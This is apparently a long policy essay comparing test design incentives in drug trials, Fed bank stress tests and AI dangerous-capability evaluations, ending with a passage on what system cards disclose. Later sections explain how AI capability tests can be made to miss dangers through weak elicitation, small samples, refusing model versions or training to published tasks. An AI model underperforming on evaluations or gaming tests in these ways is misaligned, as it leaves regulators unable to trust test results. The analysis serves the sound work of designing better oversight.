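In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles apply this kind of analysis to AI algorithms whose harm to outsiders is highly uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough on its own to achieve the best outcome for society. If tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability for harm comes close, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause.

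The running example suggests why a test makes limited liability more effective. Suppose courts always make a developer pay for a dangerous release, up to the limit of what it owns. If the model is untested and has a 30% prior probability of being dangerous, the developer holds it back only if it stands to lose more than $333 million. After an alarm that proves danger, the threshold falls to $100 million, the value of the release. Liability can then deter the release even if the developer can pay little more than a ninth of the $900 million harm.

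The 2025–2026 version of their work instead favours having developers test an algorithm in a sandbox, a supervised, small-scale trial, before a decision on release. The difference seems to depend on who acts on the test result. Under testing with liability, the developer still decides whether to release, so the threat of damages has to give it a reason to stop after an alarm. If the regulator decides after seeing the result, it can block a dangerous release even by a company with nothing to lose.

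A release decision is only as reliable as the test behind it. A sandbox may not reveal harm that arises only with millions of users or a determined attacker. Liability covers such harm too, and it makes use of information that only the developer has. A developer with private reasons to put the probability of danger at 80% would still put it at 17% after a clean result on the 95% test, while the regulator would put it at only 2.1%. But that developer would hold the model back only if it expected to pay more than $600 million for a dangerous release, which is more than many companies could pay.

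## How far do drug companies' trial designs favour their own products?

A drug company usually pays for the trials of its own product and helps decide what they compare, whom they enrol and how long they last. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) reports that companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Governments, universities and rival companies also fund trials of the same drugs, so researchers can check how much the results depend on who paid.

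### How a design can tilt the result

Suppose half of the patients who take a new drug respond to it, and its maker runs a trial that gives the drug to 200 patients and compares them with another 200. The company hopes for a statistically significant win, a lead so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. The likelihood of such a win depends heavily on what the other group takes.

| Treatment in the other group | Share of patients who respond | Chance of a significant win for the new drug |
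|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35% | 86% |
| Rival drug at a poor dose | 40% | 52% |
| Rival drug at its best dose | 50% | 2.5% |

A company can also choose a comparator that is weak on the one outcome the trial measures. After its painkiller Vioxx won approval, Merck ran a trial whose stated purpose was to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller known to irritate the stomach. Oostrom quotes Merck's chief scientist, who counted the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

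The best-documented cases of doubtful dosing come from antipsychotics, the main drugs for schizophrenia. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared two newer antipsychotics. By the mid-1990s, studies had shown that risperidone works best at 4–8 mg a day and that higher doses add side effects but no benefit. Risperidone's maker used 2–6 mg in its own trials, but competitors consistently used more, and several trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. A sponsor can therefore set a rival drug's dose too high or too low, depending on whether it would gain more from the drug's side effects or from its reduced effectiveness.

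Companies can often defend such doses. Psychiatric Times describes a dispute over a trial by Eli Lilly, olanzapine's maker, that allowed 4–12 mg of risperidone. Lilly's researchers replied that this range matched risperidone's approved label and that the typical dose in the trial was 7.2 mg, within the range Heres and colleagues recommend. Heres and colleagues accept that the designers of the earliest trials probably could not have known the best dose.

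The choice of patients can also handicap a rival. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years before several newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients in those trials may already have failed to respond to it. Heres and colleagues found that trial reports seldom stated whether such patients had been excluded. If a fifth of the patients did not respond to the rival before and do not respond now, the rival's response rate in the example drops from 50% to 40%, which helps the new drug as much as the poor dose did. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, also backed a trial that found the herbal remedy St John's wort ineffective against major depression. Critics objected that the patients were so ill that even the herb's advocates would not have expected it to work.

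A short trial favours a drug that starts quickly. Doctors must raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine in steps, whereas patients can start olanzapine at the full dose, so a short comparison may end before the slower drug has had its full effect. Long trials can also mislead. Some treat everyone for up to eight weeks and then, for up to a year, follow only the patients who responded, so the second-stage results describe people for whom the drug had already worked.

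A sponsor also picks the endpoint, which is the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded. A surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement, stands in for what patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A government-funded trial then found that patients on these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo. A composite endpoint counts several kinds of event as one. Suppose 4% of patients die with or without a drug, but the drug lowers the share who survive and need hospital admission from 20% to 14%. Its maker can report that "death or admission" fell from 24% to 18%, although the drug did not reduce deaths. A sponsor that measures many outcomes is also more likely to find a benefit by chance. Heres and colleagues describe a research group that corrected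 for this in one study of patients' mental abilities but not in a comparable one.

In a non-inferiority trial, the company tries to show only that its drug is not worse than the rival by more than a chosen margin. Suppose the true response rate is 45% for the new drug and 50% for the rival. With 200 patients per group, the new drug passes 17% of the time if the margin is 10 percentage points and 85% of the time if the margin is 20. Heres and colleagues object to trials that accepted a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's reduction in symptoms. A placebo might come close to that. In the company-sponsored trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that Oostrom collected, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo, so the placebo's response rate was about two thirds of the drug's.

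A company with a drug that works wants a large trial. If the rival drug is given at a poor dose, the company's chance of a statistically significant win is 29% with 100 patients per group and 81% with 400. A very large trial can also make a trivial advantage statistically significant. With 5,000 patients per group, a drug that helps 50% of patients has an 85% chance of a significant win over one that helps 47%.

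In *Design and Reporting Modifications in Industry-Sponsored Comparative Psychopharmacology Trials*, Safer sorted the design and reporting choices that favour sponsors of psychiatric drugs into 13 categories, and saw strong circumstantial evidence of marketing motives. Examples like these show that a sponsor can bias a trial in its favour, but not how often this happens or how much difference it makes. Heres and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found changed any result.

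### How often the sponsor's drug wins

The broadest evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research. It pooled 75 papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

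The methods of company-funded trials looked no worse than those of other trials on the usual checklist, which includes how researchers assign patients to groups and whether they lose track of any. Company-funded trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug. But a trial can pass all these checks and still test the rival drug at the wrong dose.

Heres and colleagues found a much stronger pattern in a smaller field. They replaced the drugs' names and doses with neutral labels in the abstracts of 30 company-funded comparisons of antipsychotics, then asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. In 27, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who paid. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments* reports that all five of Lilly's trials comparing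 its drug olanzapine with risperidone favoured olanzapine.

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, looked beyond psychiatry. From a random half of the trials published in 2011, they selected the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 patients. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding, and 3.2 times as high with a non-inferiority or equivalence design. Of the 57 industry-funded trials that used one of these designs, 55 had favourable results. Larger trials were no more likely to have favourable results. Companies rarely joined in funding a comparison of their own products, and only three of the 182 industry-funded trials had two sponsors that each owned one of the competing drugs.

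The figure of 55 out of 57 reflects the trial design as much as the funders. In *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) re-examined their own collection of 175 non-inferiority comparisons and found 83% were favourable, with no important difference by source of funding. They call the design "very 'safe'" for a company. Anyone who uses it will probably succeed, and Flacco and colleagues found that companies use it more often.

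Newer studies suggest the same. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Researchers may cite successful trials more often, which would raise both figures. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reported positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of others. The difference was not statistically significant among trials with an active comparator (85% against 71%) or among those with a placebo or no comparator (89% against 80%). The choice of comparator may explain part of the overall difference, or the 37 trials without industry funding may be too few to support a firm conclusion.

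### Do companies just back winners?

A company that knows its drug well will tend to pay for trials it expects the drug to win. This would produce a gap between the results of industry trials and others even if every trial were fair. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that sponsorship was the main factor in the results of trials of cholesterol-lowering statins, and it lists this choice of trials among the possible explanations.

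The antipsychotics olanzapine and risperidone each beat the other in trials run by their own makers. Companies' choosing to run trials when their drug really is better cannot easily explain this. If Lilly ran its trials because olanzapine really was better, trials by risperidone's maker should have found the same. Both results could be right if each company tested the patients or outcomes for which its drug is truly better, but then neither company's trials would support a general claim that one drug beats the other.

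Oostrom compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funding. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved, on top of an average advantage of 0.35 over the weakest treatment in the trial. Its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%.

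Companies fund trials of drugs they expect to do well, as Oostrom also found, and they choose weaker comparators, but neither habit can explain why trials of the same two drugs give different results depending on who funded them. Timing might explain it, because companies run more of the early trials, and a drug that won approval through lucky early results would look worse later. When Oostrom kept only trials published after approval, the effect of sponsorship shrank by only 15%. The effect was largest where rival companies had funded trials of the same pair, as one would expect if both companies were biasing the evidence in their own favour.

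Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, give the innocent explanation more support. They studied results in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, and found no cluster of results that only just reached significance, which would have suggested tampering. Late-stage trials did report significant results more often than mid-stage ones, but for large companies nearly all of the difference arose because they continued only with drugs that had done well. Part of the difference remained unexplained for small companies.

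### Tilted trials or missing ones?

Oostrom's evidence suggests that sponsors' drugs look better in published trials mainly because companies publish the favourable results, rather than because they design trials to favour their own products. Trials comparing the same two drugs were similar in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness regardless of who paid for them, and the remaining differences accounted for only about 4% of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well.

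When Oostrom added 77 unpublished trials to the data, the effect fell by 20%. Many more trials are presumably missing, since only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data. If the data contained only a quarter of all trials run, and the missing ones resembled the known unpublished ones, the effect would fall by about 90%, though this is a rough calculation with a wide margin of error.

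Trial design may still favour sponsors' products. Oostrom compares trials of the same two drugs, so the method can't measure the effect of choosing the comparator, which might be a sponsor's most powerful design choice. The data also omit features such as how closely doctors monitored patients. The features they do include could explain up to 45% of the effect, the upper end of the confidence interval. It may also be unusually hard to predict which design will make a psychiatric drug look good.

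The antipsychotic trials, about a quarter of Oostrom's sample, show no statistically significant sponsorship effect on their own. Heres and colleagues found that sponsors won nine times out of ten in the same field, but they rated what the abstracts emphasised, while Oostrom used one standard measure of symptoms for every trial. Part of the pattern in Heres and colleagues' results may therefore come from how companies described their findings.

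### What registration changed

From July 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law also required results to be posted. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after 2005, and probably smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though attitudes to openness were changing at the same time.

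*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares the FDA's reviews with what doctors read in journals, which is a better way to identify missing results. The comparison is possible because a company that wants approval must report all of its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, which also receives the plans beforehand.

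| | 12 older antidepressants (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer antidepressants (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average effect according to the FDA | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journal articles overstated the older drugs' effect by about a third and the newer drugs' by about a fifth. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. Six negative trials of the other two newer drugs were never published. Two more were published only in a combined article, which handled dropouts differently and so reported a significant result that neither trial had shown. The comparison covers only four newer drugs, all from one class, so the improvement may not hold for other drugs. It also leaves out trials run after approval, which make up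 most of Oostrom's sample.

Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues report that the American government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and that many journals still published trials that had not been registered in time. Companies also control the data. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor.

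Even a sponsor that complied fully with the rules could register a trial with a weak comparator or a generous margin, run it as planned and report every result. Registration lets readers see these choices beforehand, but someone still has to object to them.

### Which choices carry over to AI

A drug company testing whether its product works wants to find an effect, while an AI developer testing for a dangerous capability may prefer to find none. Most of the design choices in drug trials have a counterpart in AI testing, but because of this difference some of them work in the opposite direction.

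| Choice in a drug trial | Counterpart in a capability test | What makes a null finding more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | What people achieve without the model | A strong comparison group, such as people using another capable model |
| Dose | Elicitation and computing budget | Too little of either |
| Endpoint | Proxy tasks and scoring | Credit only for complete success |
| Non-inferiority margin | The increase in ability that counts as negligible | A wide margin |
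| Sample size | Number of tasks, attempts or participants | A small number |
| Patients | The people using the model, and the version they use | Unskilled users, or a version that refuses requests |
| Length of follow-up | Time allowed for the task | A short limit |

The comparator and the margin matter only in tests of how much a model helps people. A test of how often a model completes hacking tasks by itself has neither. A drug company can skew a trial through the rival's dose, whereas an AI developer skews a test by getting less than full performance from its own model. The check that exposed the antipsychotic trials is also mostly missing before an AI model's release. Janssen, the maker of risperidone, could run its own trials against olanzapine, but a competing AI company cannot test an unreleased model.

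The difference in aims matters most for sample size. Suppose a model raises the share of beginners who can complete a dangerous task from 10% to 20%. The table shows how often a trial would find a statistically significant increase and how often it would miss the effect.

| People in each group | Finds the increase | Misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 71% |
| 200 | 80% | 20% |
| 400 | 98% | 2% |

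A company that needed to prove this effect would pay for 400 people per group, but a developer that hoped to find no effect would do better with 50 and would save money. So the large samples in industry drug trials are no reason to expect large samples in AI tests.

Drug companies face the same temptation when they test for side effects, because they too would rather find nothing. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 500, there is a 67% chance that a trial giving it to 200 people will include no case. Safety results are therefore the closest parallel to dangerous-capability tests, but there is little evidence on them. The Cochrane review found only four papers that compared results on harms by sponsor. It estimated a ratio of 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with no bias or with a large bias in either direction.

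In a non-inferiority trial, the company claiming that there is no important difference bears the burden of proof. A regulator could remove the advantage of small samples in the same way, by requiring the developer to rule out an increase in task completion of more than five percentage points, rather than merely fail to find one. If 10% of people completed the task with or without the model, the developer would succeed 13% of the time with 50 people per group and 91% of the time with 800. The developer would therefore want the larger trial, though recruiting 1,600 people may be impractical.

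Such a rule would not fix poor elicitation, because a larger trial doesn't help if the participants never learned to use the model well.

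## What happens when the regulator chooses the test, as with banks?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, chooses the annual stress test for large American banks, runs it and publishes the results, whereas drug companies design the trials of their own products. Bank regulators sometimes have reasons to choose a less informative test than they could and to withhold some of what they learn.

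### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve's stress test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The Fed begins by designing a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

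The Fed then feeds each bank's data on its loans and trading positions into statistical models that project how much the bank would lose and earn in such a recession. It uses these projections to estimate the effect on the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. The Fed expresses capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

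A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital. If the models project $9 billion of losses and $5 billion of income, its capital falls to $8 billion and its ratio from 12% to 8%. The Fed publishes this result and uses it to help set the bank's capital requirement. The bank must hold a basic 4.5%, plus a buffer equal to the projected fall of four percentage points and a year's planned dividends. If those dividends come to 0.5%, the requirement is 9%, and a bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses. A harsher scenario or a more pessimistic loss model therefore costs the bank money directly.

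### The American test of 2009 and the European tests of 2010 and 2011

The first American stress test came in the middle of the financial crisis. Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a Fed governor, recalls it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* as an improvised attempt to restore confidence in the banks. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, promised that the government would supply any capital that a weak bank couldn't raise from private investors. European supervisors then ran their own tests.

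| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks found short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Published for each bank | Projected losses by type of loan | Overall result and, for most banks, government bond holdings | About 3,000 figures, including government bonds by country |
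| Banks that passed and soon needed rescue | None | Allied Irish Banks, Bank of Ireland | Dexia, Bankia |

After the American results, investors bought new shares in most of the banks that had fallen short, and only one, the car lender GMAC, needed more government money. Ireland's two largest banks passed the European test in July 2010 but lost deposits through the autumn. In November the Irish government accepted an €85 billion rescue package, largely because of its banks' losses. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably in July 2011 but had to be broken up that October. Spain nationalised Bankia the following May.

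The European tests had low sensitivity to the risk that a government might not repay its debts, which was what worried investors most. The 2010 test marked down only the government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of their government bonds to maturity. The 2011 test assumed modest losses on the bonds held to maturity. Both tests measured capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it couldn't borrow. The 2011 disclosures were still useful because investors who thought the official assumptions were too mild could apply their own to the published bond holdings.

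These three tests are too few to show that disclosure calmed the American crisis. The American economy was about to recover, and the promise of government capital may have reassured investors more than the disclosed figures did.

### Why a regulator might reveal less than it knows

Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, study a regulator that already has information about banks and must decide how much to publish. Disclosure can destroy the banks' opportunities to share risk, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Banks can share losses only before everyone knows which of them will lose, just as people can insure each other's houses against fire only before they know whose house will burn.

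Suppose, as a simple version, that there are 100 banks of two types, strong and weak. Each must raise $100 million this week by selling its loans, or fail. A strong bank's loans are worth $120 million and a weak bank's are worth $80 million. Investors pay what they think the loans are worth on average, and a strong bank would rather sell too cheaply than fail.

| Strong and weak banks | Survivors with no disclosure | Survivors with full disclosure | Survivors with the best partial disclosure |
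|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times: 60 strong, 40 weak | 100 | 60 | No improvement possible |
| Bad times: 30 strong, 70 weak | 0 | 30 | 60 |

In normal times the average bank's loans are worth $104 million, so every bank survives as long as nobody knows which are weak. In bad times the average is $92 million, and every bank fails if the regulator discloses nothing. The regulator's best option is then to pass the 30 strong banks and 30 of the weak ones, so that the loans of a passing bank are worth exactly $100 million on average. An earlier version of the paper by Goldstein and Leitner also finds, in its own setting, that no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. The published version also finds cases where full disclosure is best, and others where the best rule is more complicated than a single cut-off.

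The regulator's rule in bad times exposes 40 of the 70 weak banks, a sensitivity of 57%. Like the developer's 74% test, it passes as many bad cases as the audience will tolerate. But the audience here is investors, who pay a fair price and so lose nothing on average, and 30 more banks survive than under full disclosure.

This argument for withholding information doesn't apply to dangerous AI models. A weak bank can survive if investors think it is probably sound and so give it the money it needs, but a dangerous model is equally dangerous whatever people believe about it. The bank example also concerns what the regulator publishes, and the regulator may know exactly which banks are weak. An AI regulator could likewise run the most sensitive test available and keep the details private if it had reason to, such as not wanting to teach attackers how testers got a model to hack.

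### Rescue money and informed investors

If the government in the example has $1.4 billion to spend in bad times, it can name all 70 weak banks and give each the $20 million it lacks. No bank fails, and strong banks get $120 million for their loans instead of $100 million, which leaves them money to lend. Alonso and Zachariadis (2021) report in *Persuading Large Investors* that in a model by Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, a stress test is more informative when the regulator has a strong fiscal position. A government without the money may start runs on weak banks by naming them, but if it discloses little, sound banks cannot prove that they are sound.

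The American and European tests fit this pattern. The US government had money ready for banks in 2009 and reported a large capital shortfall. The European Union had no common fund for banks, and some national governments were close to needing rescue themselves. But European officials also had a political reason not to assume that a member state would default, because this would have suggested that they expected it.

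Alonso and Zachariadis study a regulator that wants private investors to save a bank so that it can avoid using public money. The rescue needs money from two large investors, each of which has done its own research. If the regulator doesn't want private money to go into an insolvent bank, a test that reveals everything is best. If it wants the bank saved even when insolvent, such a test is never best. When investors start out pessimistic, the regulator chooses a test whose bad result proves insolvency, like the developer's alarm. When they are moderately optimistic, it chooses a test whose good result is strong enough that both ignore their own research and invest.

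Better-informed investors can make the regulator's test either more or less informative. Suppose a bank is 40% likely to be insolvent, and a single investor will put in money only if this probability is 20% or less. If the investor's own research is right 60% of the time, the test must catch 75% of insolvent banks for a clean result to persuade the investor despite unfavourable research. If the research is right 80% of the time, the test must catch 91%. If it is right 90% of the time, the regulator's best test catches 97% of insolvent banks but raises false alarms on 29% of sound ones. False alarms now matter less to the regulator because an investor with favourable research would invest even after an alarm. This test cannot be ranked as more or less informative than the previous one.

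A public body that controls a test can therefore prefer a weak one if it wants the applicant to succeed. A government hoping to build up a national AI industry might do this. A regulator can also have the opposite bias. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) cites work by Shapiro and Zeng in which a regulator concerned for its reputation makes stress tests too tough.

### Should the bank know the test in advance?

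Leitner and Williams ask whether the regulator should show banks the models it will use to test them. The regulator would hide the models to stop banks from preparing too narrowly for the test, whereas in earlier sections it was the developer who could gain by hiding its test from the regulator. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

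In the paper's model, a bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough prediction from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits only if that asset would hold up well enough. A bank that fails the test has to switch to the safe asset and bears an extra cost, such as a fall in its share price.

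Suppose a bank earns $10 million from any risky loan that passes. The regulator's model passes 80% of good loans and 20% of bad ones, while an easier version passes 95% of good loans and 40% of bad ones. The table shows the results for 100 good and 100 bad potential loans.

| Test | Cost to the bank of failing | Good loans that remain | Bad loans that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Any | 80 | 20 |
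| Secret | $5 million | 80 | 0 |
| Secret | $50 million | 0 | 0 |
| Secret and easier | $50 million | 95 | 0 |
| Secret and easier | $5 million | 95 | 40 |

When the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes every loan it can see will pass, including 20 it knows are bad. If failing costs the bank $5 million, keeping the model secret stops it from making the bad loans, because each would lose $2 million on average. If failing costs $50 million, secrecy makes even good loans too risky, and society loses useful lending. The regulator can restore the good loans by using the easier test, which still deters the bad ones.

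Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to choose the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full transparency. The last row of the table shows why the choice of pass mark matters. A bank that suffers little from failing takes advantage of the easier test, so one pass mark may not suit every bank. But if banks differ enough and the regulator has to treat them alike, transparency is better.

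Telling banks only whether the model's prediction for an asset is above or below some level can be better than either revealing the whole model or keeping it secret. A low prediction deters banks from investing, so the regulator can prevent bad investments without failing so many good ones, although a high prediction encourages too much risk. This partial disclosure is most useful when banks are very keen on risky assets. Publishing how the model treats sample portfolios, as the Fed already did, may also lead banks to hold similar assets and so get into trouble together.

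### The Fed opens its models

The Fed once gave only a broad description of its stress test models. In 2019 it began to publish some equations and the results for hypothetical loan portfolios, but not the complete models. In December 2024 it announced changes to the test, and the same month bank lobby groups sued for more transparency and a say in the test's design.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its stress test models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* (Volkova) reported that the proposal could lead to full disclosure of the models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the existing test had little transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no real way to appeal. She also said that the board hoped to avoid litigation and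 that the rules for regulated firms should be clear (*Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency*, regreport.info, 2025). Banks had long complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still face an unexpected and costly failure.

Barr opposed the proposal. In the *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that disclosure would make the test "weaker and less credible", partly because banks would game it and partly because the Fed would choose less conservative models. He argued that this would lower capital requirements. Such modelling choices can look minor. For example, the 2026 test shortened the period for selling certain complex securities in a crisis from 12 months to three, which an expert quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, thought "a bit aggressive".

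In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. Barr dissented again, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that public comment on the models was already making the tests "stagnate", since the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks. Because of the extension, the June results changed no bank's buffer. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the results showed the smallest overall fall in capital since the test was reformed in 2020.

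The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline, describes the changes. Each year the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks instead of one and count the more damaging one. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

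Averaging makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. If a bank takes more risk and the buffer required by its latest test rises from 3% to 5%, it has to hold only 4% in the first year. Barr, the one dissenter, warned that the test would lose credibility and no longer measure effectively whether the largest banks had enough capital. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the pressure group Better Markets, who would stop using the test to set capital requirements. Supervisors could then use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would have less reason to game the test, but a bad result would no longer automatically raise their capital requirements.

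Nobody can yet tell who is right. The good results in June could reflect healthier banks, a milder scenario or more lenient models. Gaming would show up only after banks had time to rearrange their portfolios, and perhaps only in the next real recession. The model of Leitner and Williams predicts the gaming that Barr fears, but it also shows that transparency can be the better choice when one rule has to cover very different banks.

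### Secret tests for AI models

AI developers can prepare for a published test in much the same way. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider an evaluator that cares about many abilities but has tasks for only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, a developer that wants a high score will train its model for those tasks and neglect the other abilities. Unlike memorising the answers, this training improves the model's ability to do the published tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out some important tasks.

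One proposal is to keep the tasks private and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer then trains for everything it thinks might come up, including tasks that the evaluator doesn't have. The loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the probabilities that the developer gives to each task coming up and the probabilities that reflect each task's real importance, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. Secrecy therefore works best when the developer knows what matters and overestimates how much of it the evaluator can test. Secrecy gives the developer no reason to work on a danger that the developer is sure nobody will test.

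The evaluator cannot keep its secret forever, because each round of testing reveals some of it. In a simple case with N possible tasks, once the developer has seen m of the evaluator's draws, the limit on the loss is 4Bm/(m + N). With 400 tasks, this limit reaches half of its maximum after 100 rounds if each round reveals four tasks, and after about 13 rounds if each reveals 32. But a score based on four tasks has roughly eight times the variance of one based on 32. Truong and colleagues suggest continuing to find neglected abilities and add tasks for them. This takes work, and HELM, a well-known collection of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

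Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on the scores of 48 AI test takers on 13,542 exam questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from these scores and gave the evaluator tasks for only four. A developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result under random private testing, but fell well short when the tests were published. The developer was a mathematical formula, so the simulation confirms the logic of the model but doesn't show how companies behave.

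The developer in this model wants a high score, so the result carries over to tests of whether an AI model refuses dangerous requests, where a high score also favors the developer. If the regulator publishes its list of requests, the developer can train the AI model to refuse those and little else. The result carries over less well to tests of dangerous capabilities, where the developer may want a low score. Secrecy makes it harder to train the AI model to fail particular tasks, but a developer that runs the test itself can get a low score through poor elicitation, even without knowing the tasks in advance.

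Bank supervisors don't have this problem because they test a bank on its accounts and loan records, from which they can calculate its losses without its help. The bank may misstate its records, but if they are accurate, it can't make the calculation worse by trying less hard. An AI model's abilities, however, appear only when somebody gets the model to use them, and AISI's results on computing budgets show how much that effort can change test results.

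Suppose a regulator keeps its test tasks secret until the day of the test. With good elicitation, the tasks would catch 95% of dangerous models without false alarms, but the developer runs them hastily and catches only 60%. With a 30% prior, the regulator thinks a model that passes has a 2.1% probability of being dangerous, but the true figure is 14.6%, which is above the regulator's 10% threshold. The regulator could run the test itself, but it may need the developer's staff to help elicit an unfamiliar model's full capabilities, and they would learn more about the tasks the more they helped. Even without their help, the developer may see every question if the model runs on the developer's computers.

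## How hard do AI developers look in practice?

AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also let a few outside groups test some models before release. In 2025 and 2026, some tests were weaker than they could have been, and in some cases a company warned about its own model even though doing so put it at a disadvantage.

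### What a system card tells a reader about sensitivity

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Under the company's safety policy, a model's dangerous capabilities in a given field can reach a High or Critical level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is at Critical for hacking, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement, which covers the ability to do AI research. The table shows what OpenAI discloses about its tests.

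| Detail | What OpenAI discloses | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | It tried several kinds of prompting and supporting software, and treats its scores as a lower bound | The true ability may be higher, but not by how much |
| Version tested | Astra itself and, for three of the four Critical biology tests, a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse | Whether refusals hid an ability |
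| Attempts | Five for each software flaw in one hacking test, four for each problem in another | How much repeated attempts help, if there is also a score for single attempts |
| Time and computing | 41 hours in total, with up to 64 helper agents, to attack a web browser | How the test compares with what an attacker could afford |
| Thresholds | Numbers for all eight current biology tests, but none in the discussion of a test of research debugging | How close the model came |
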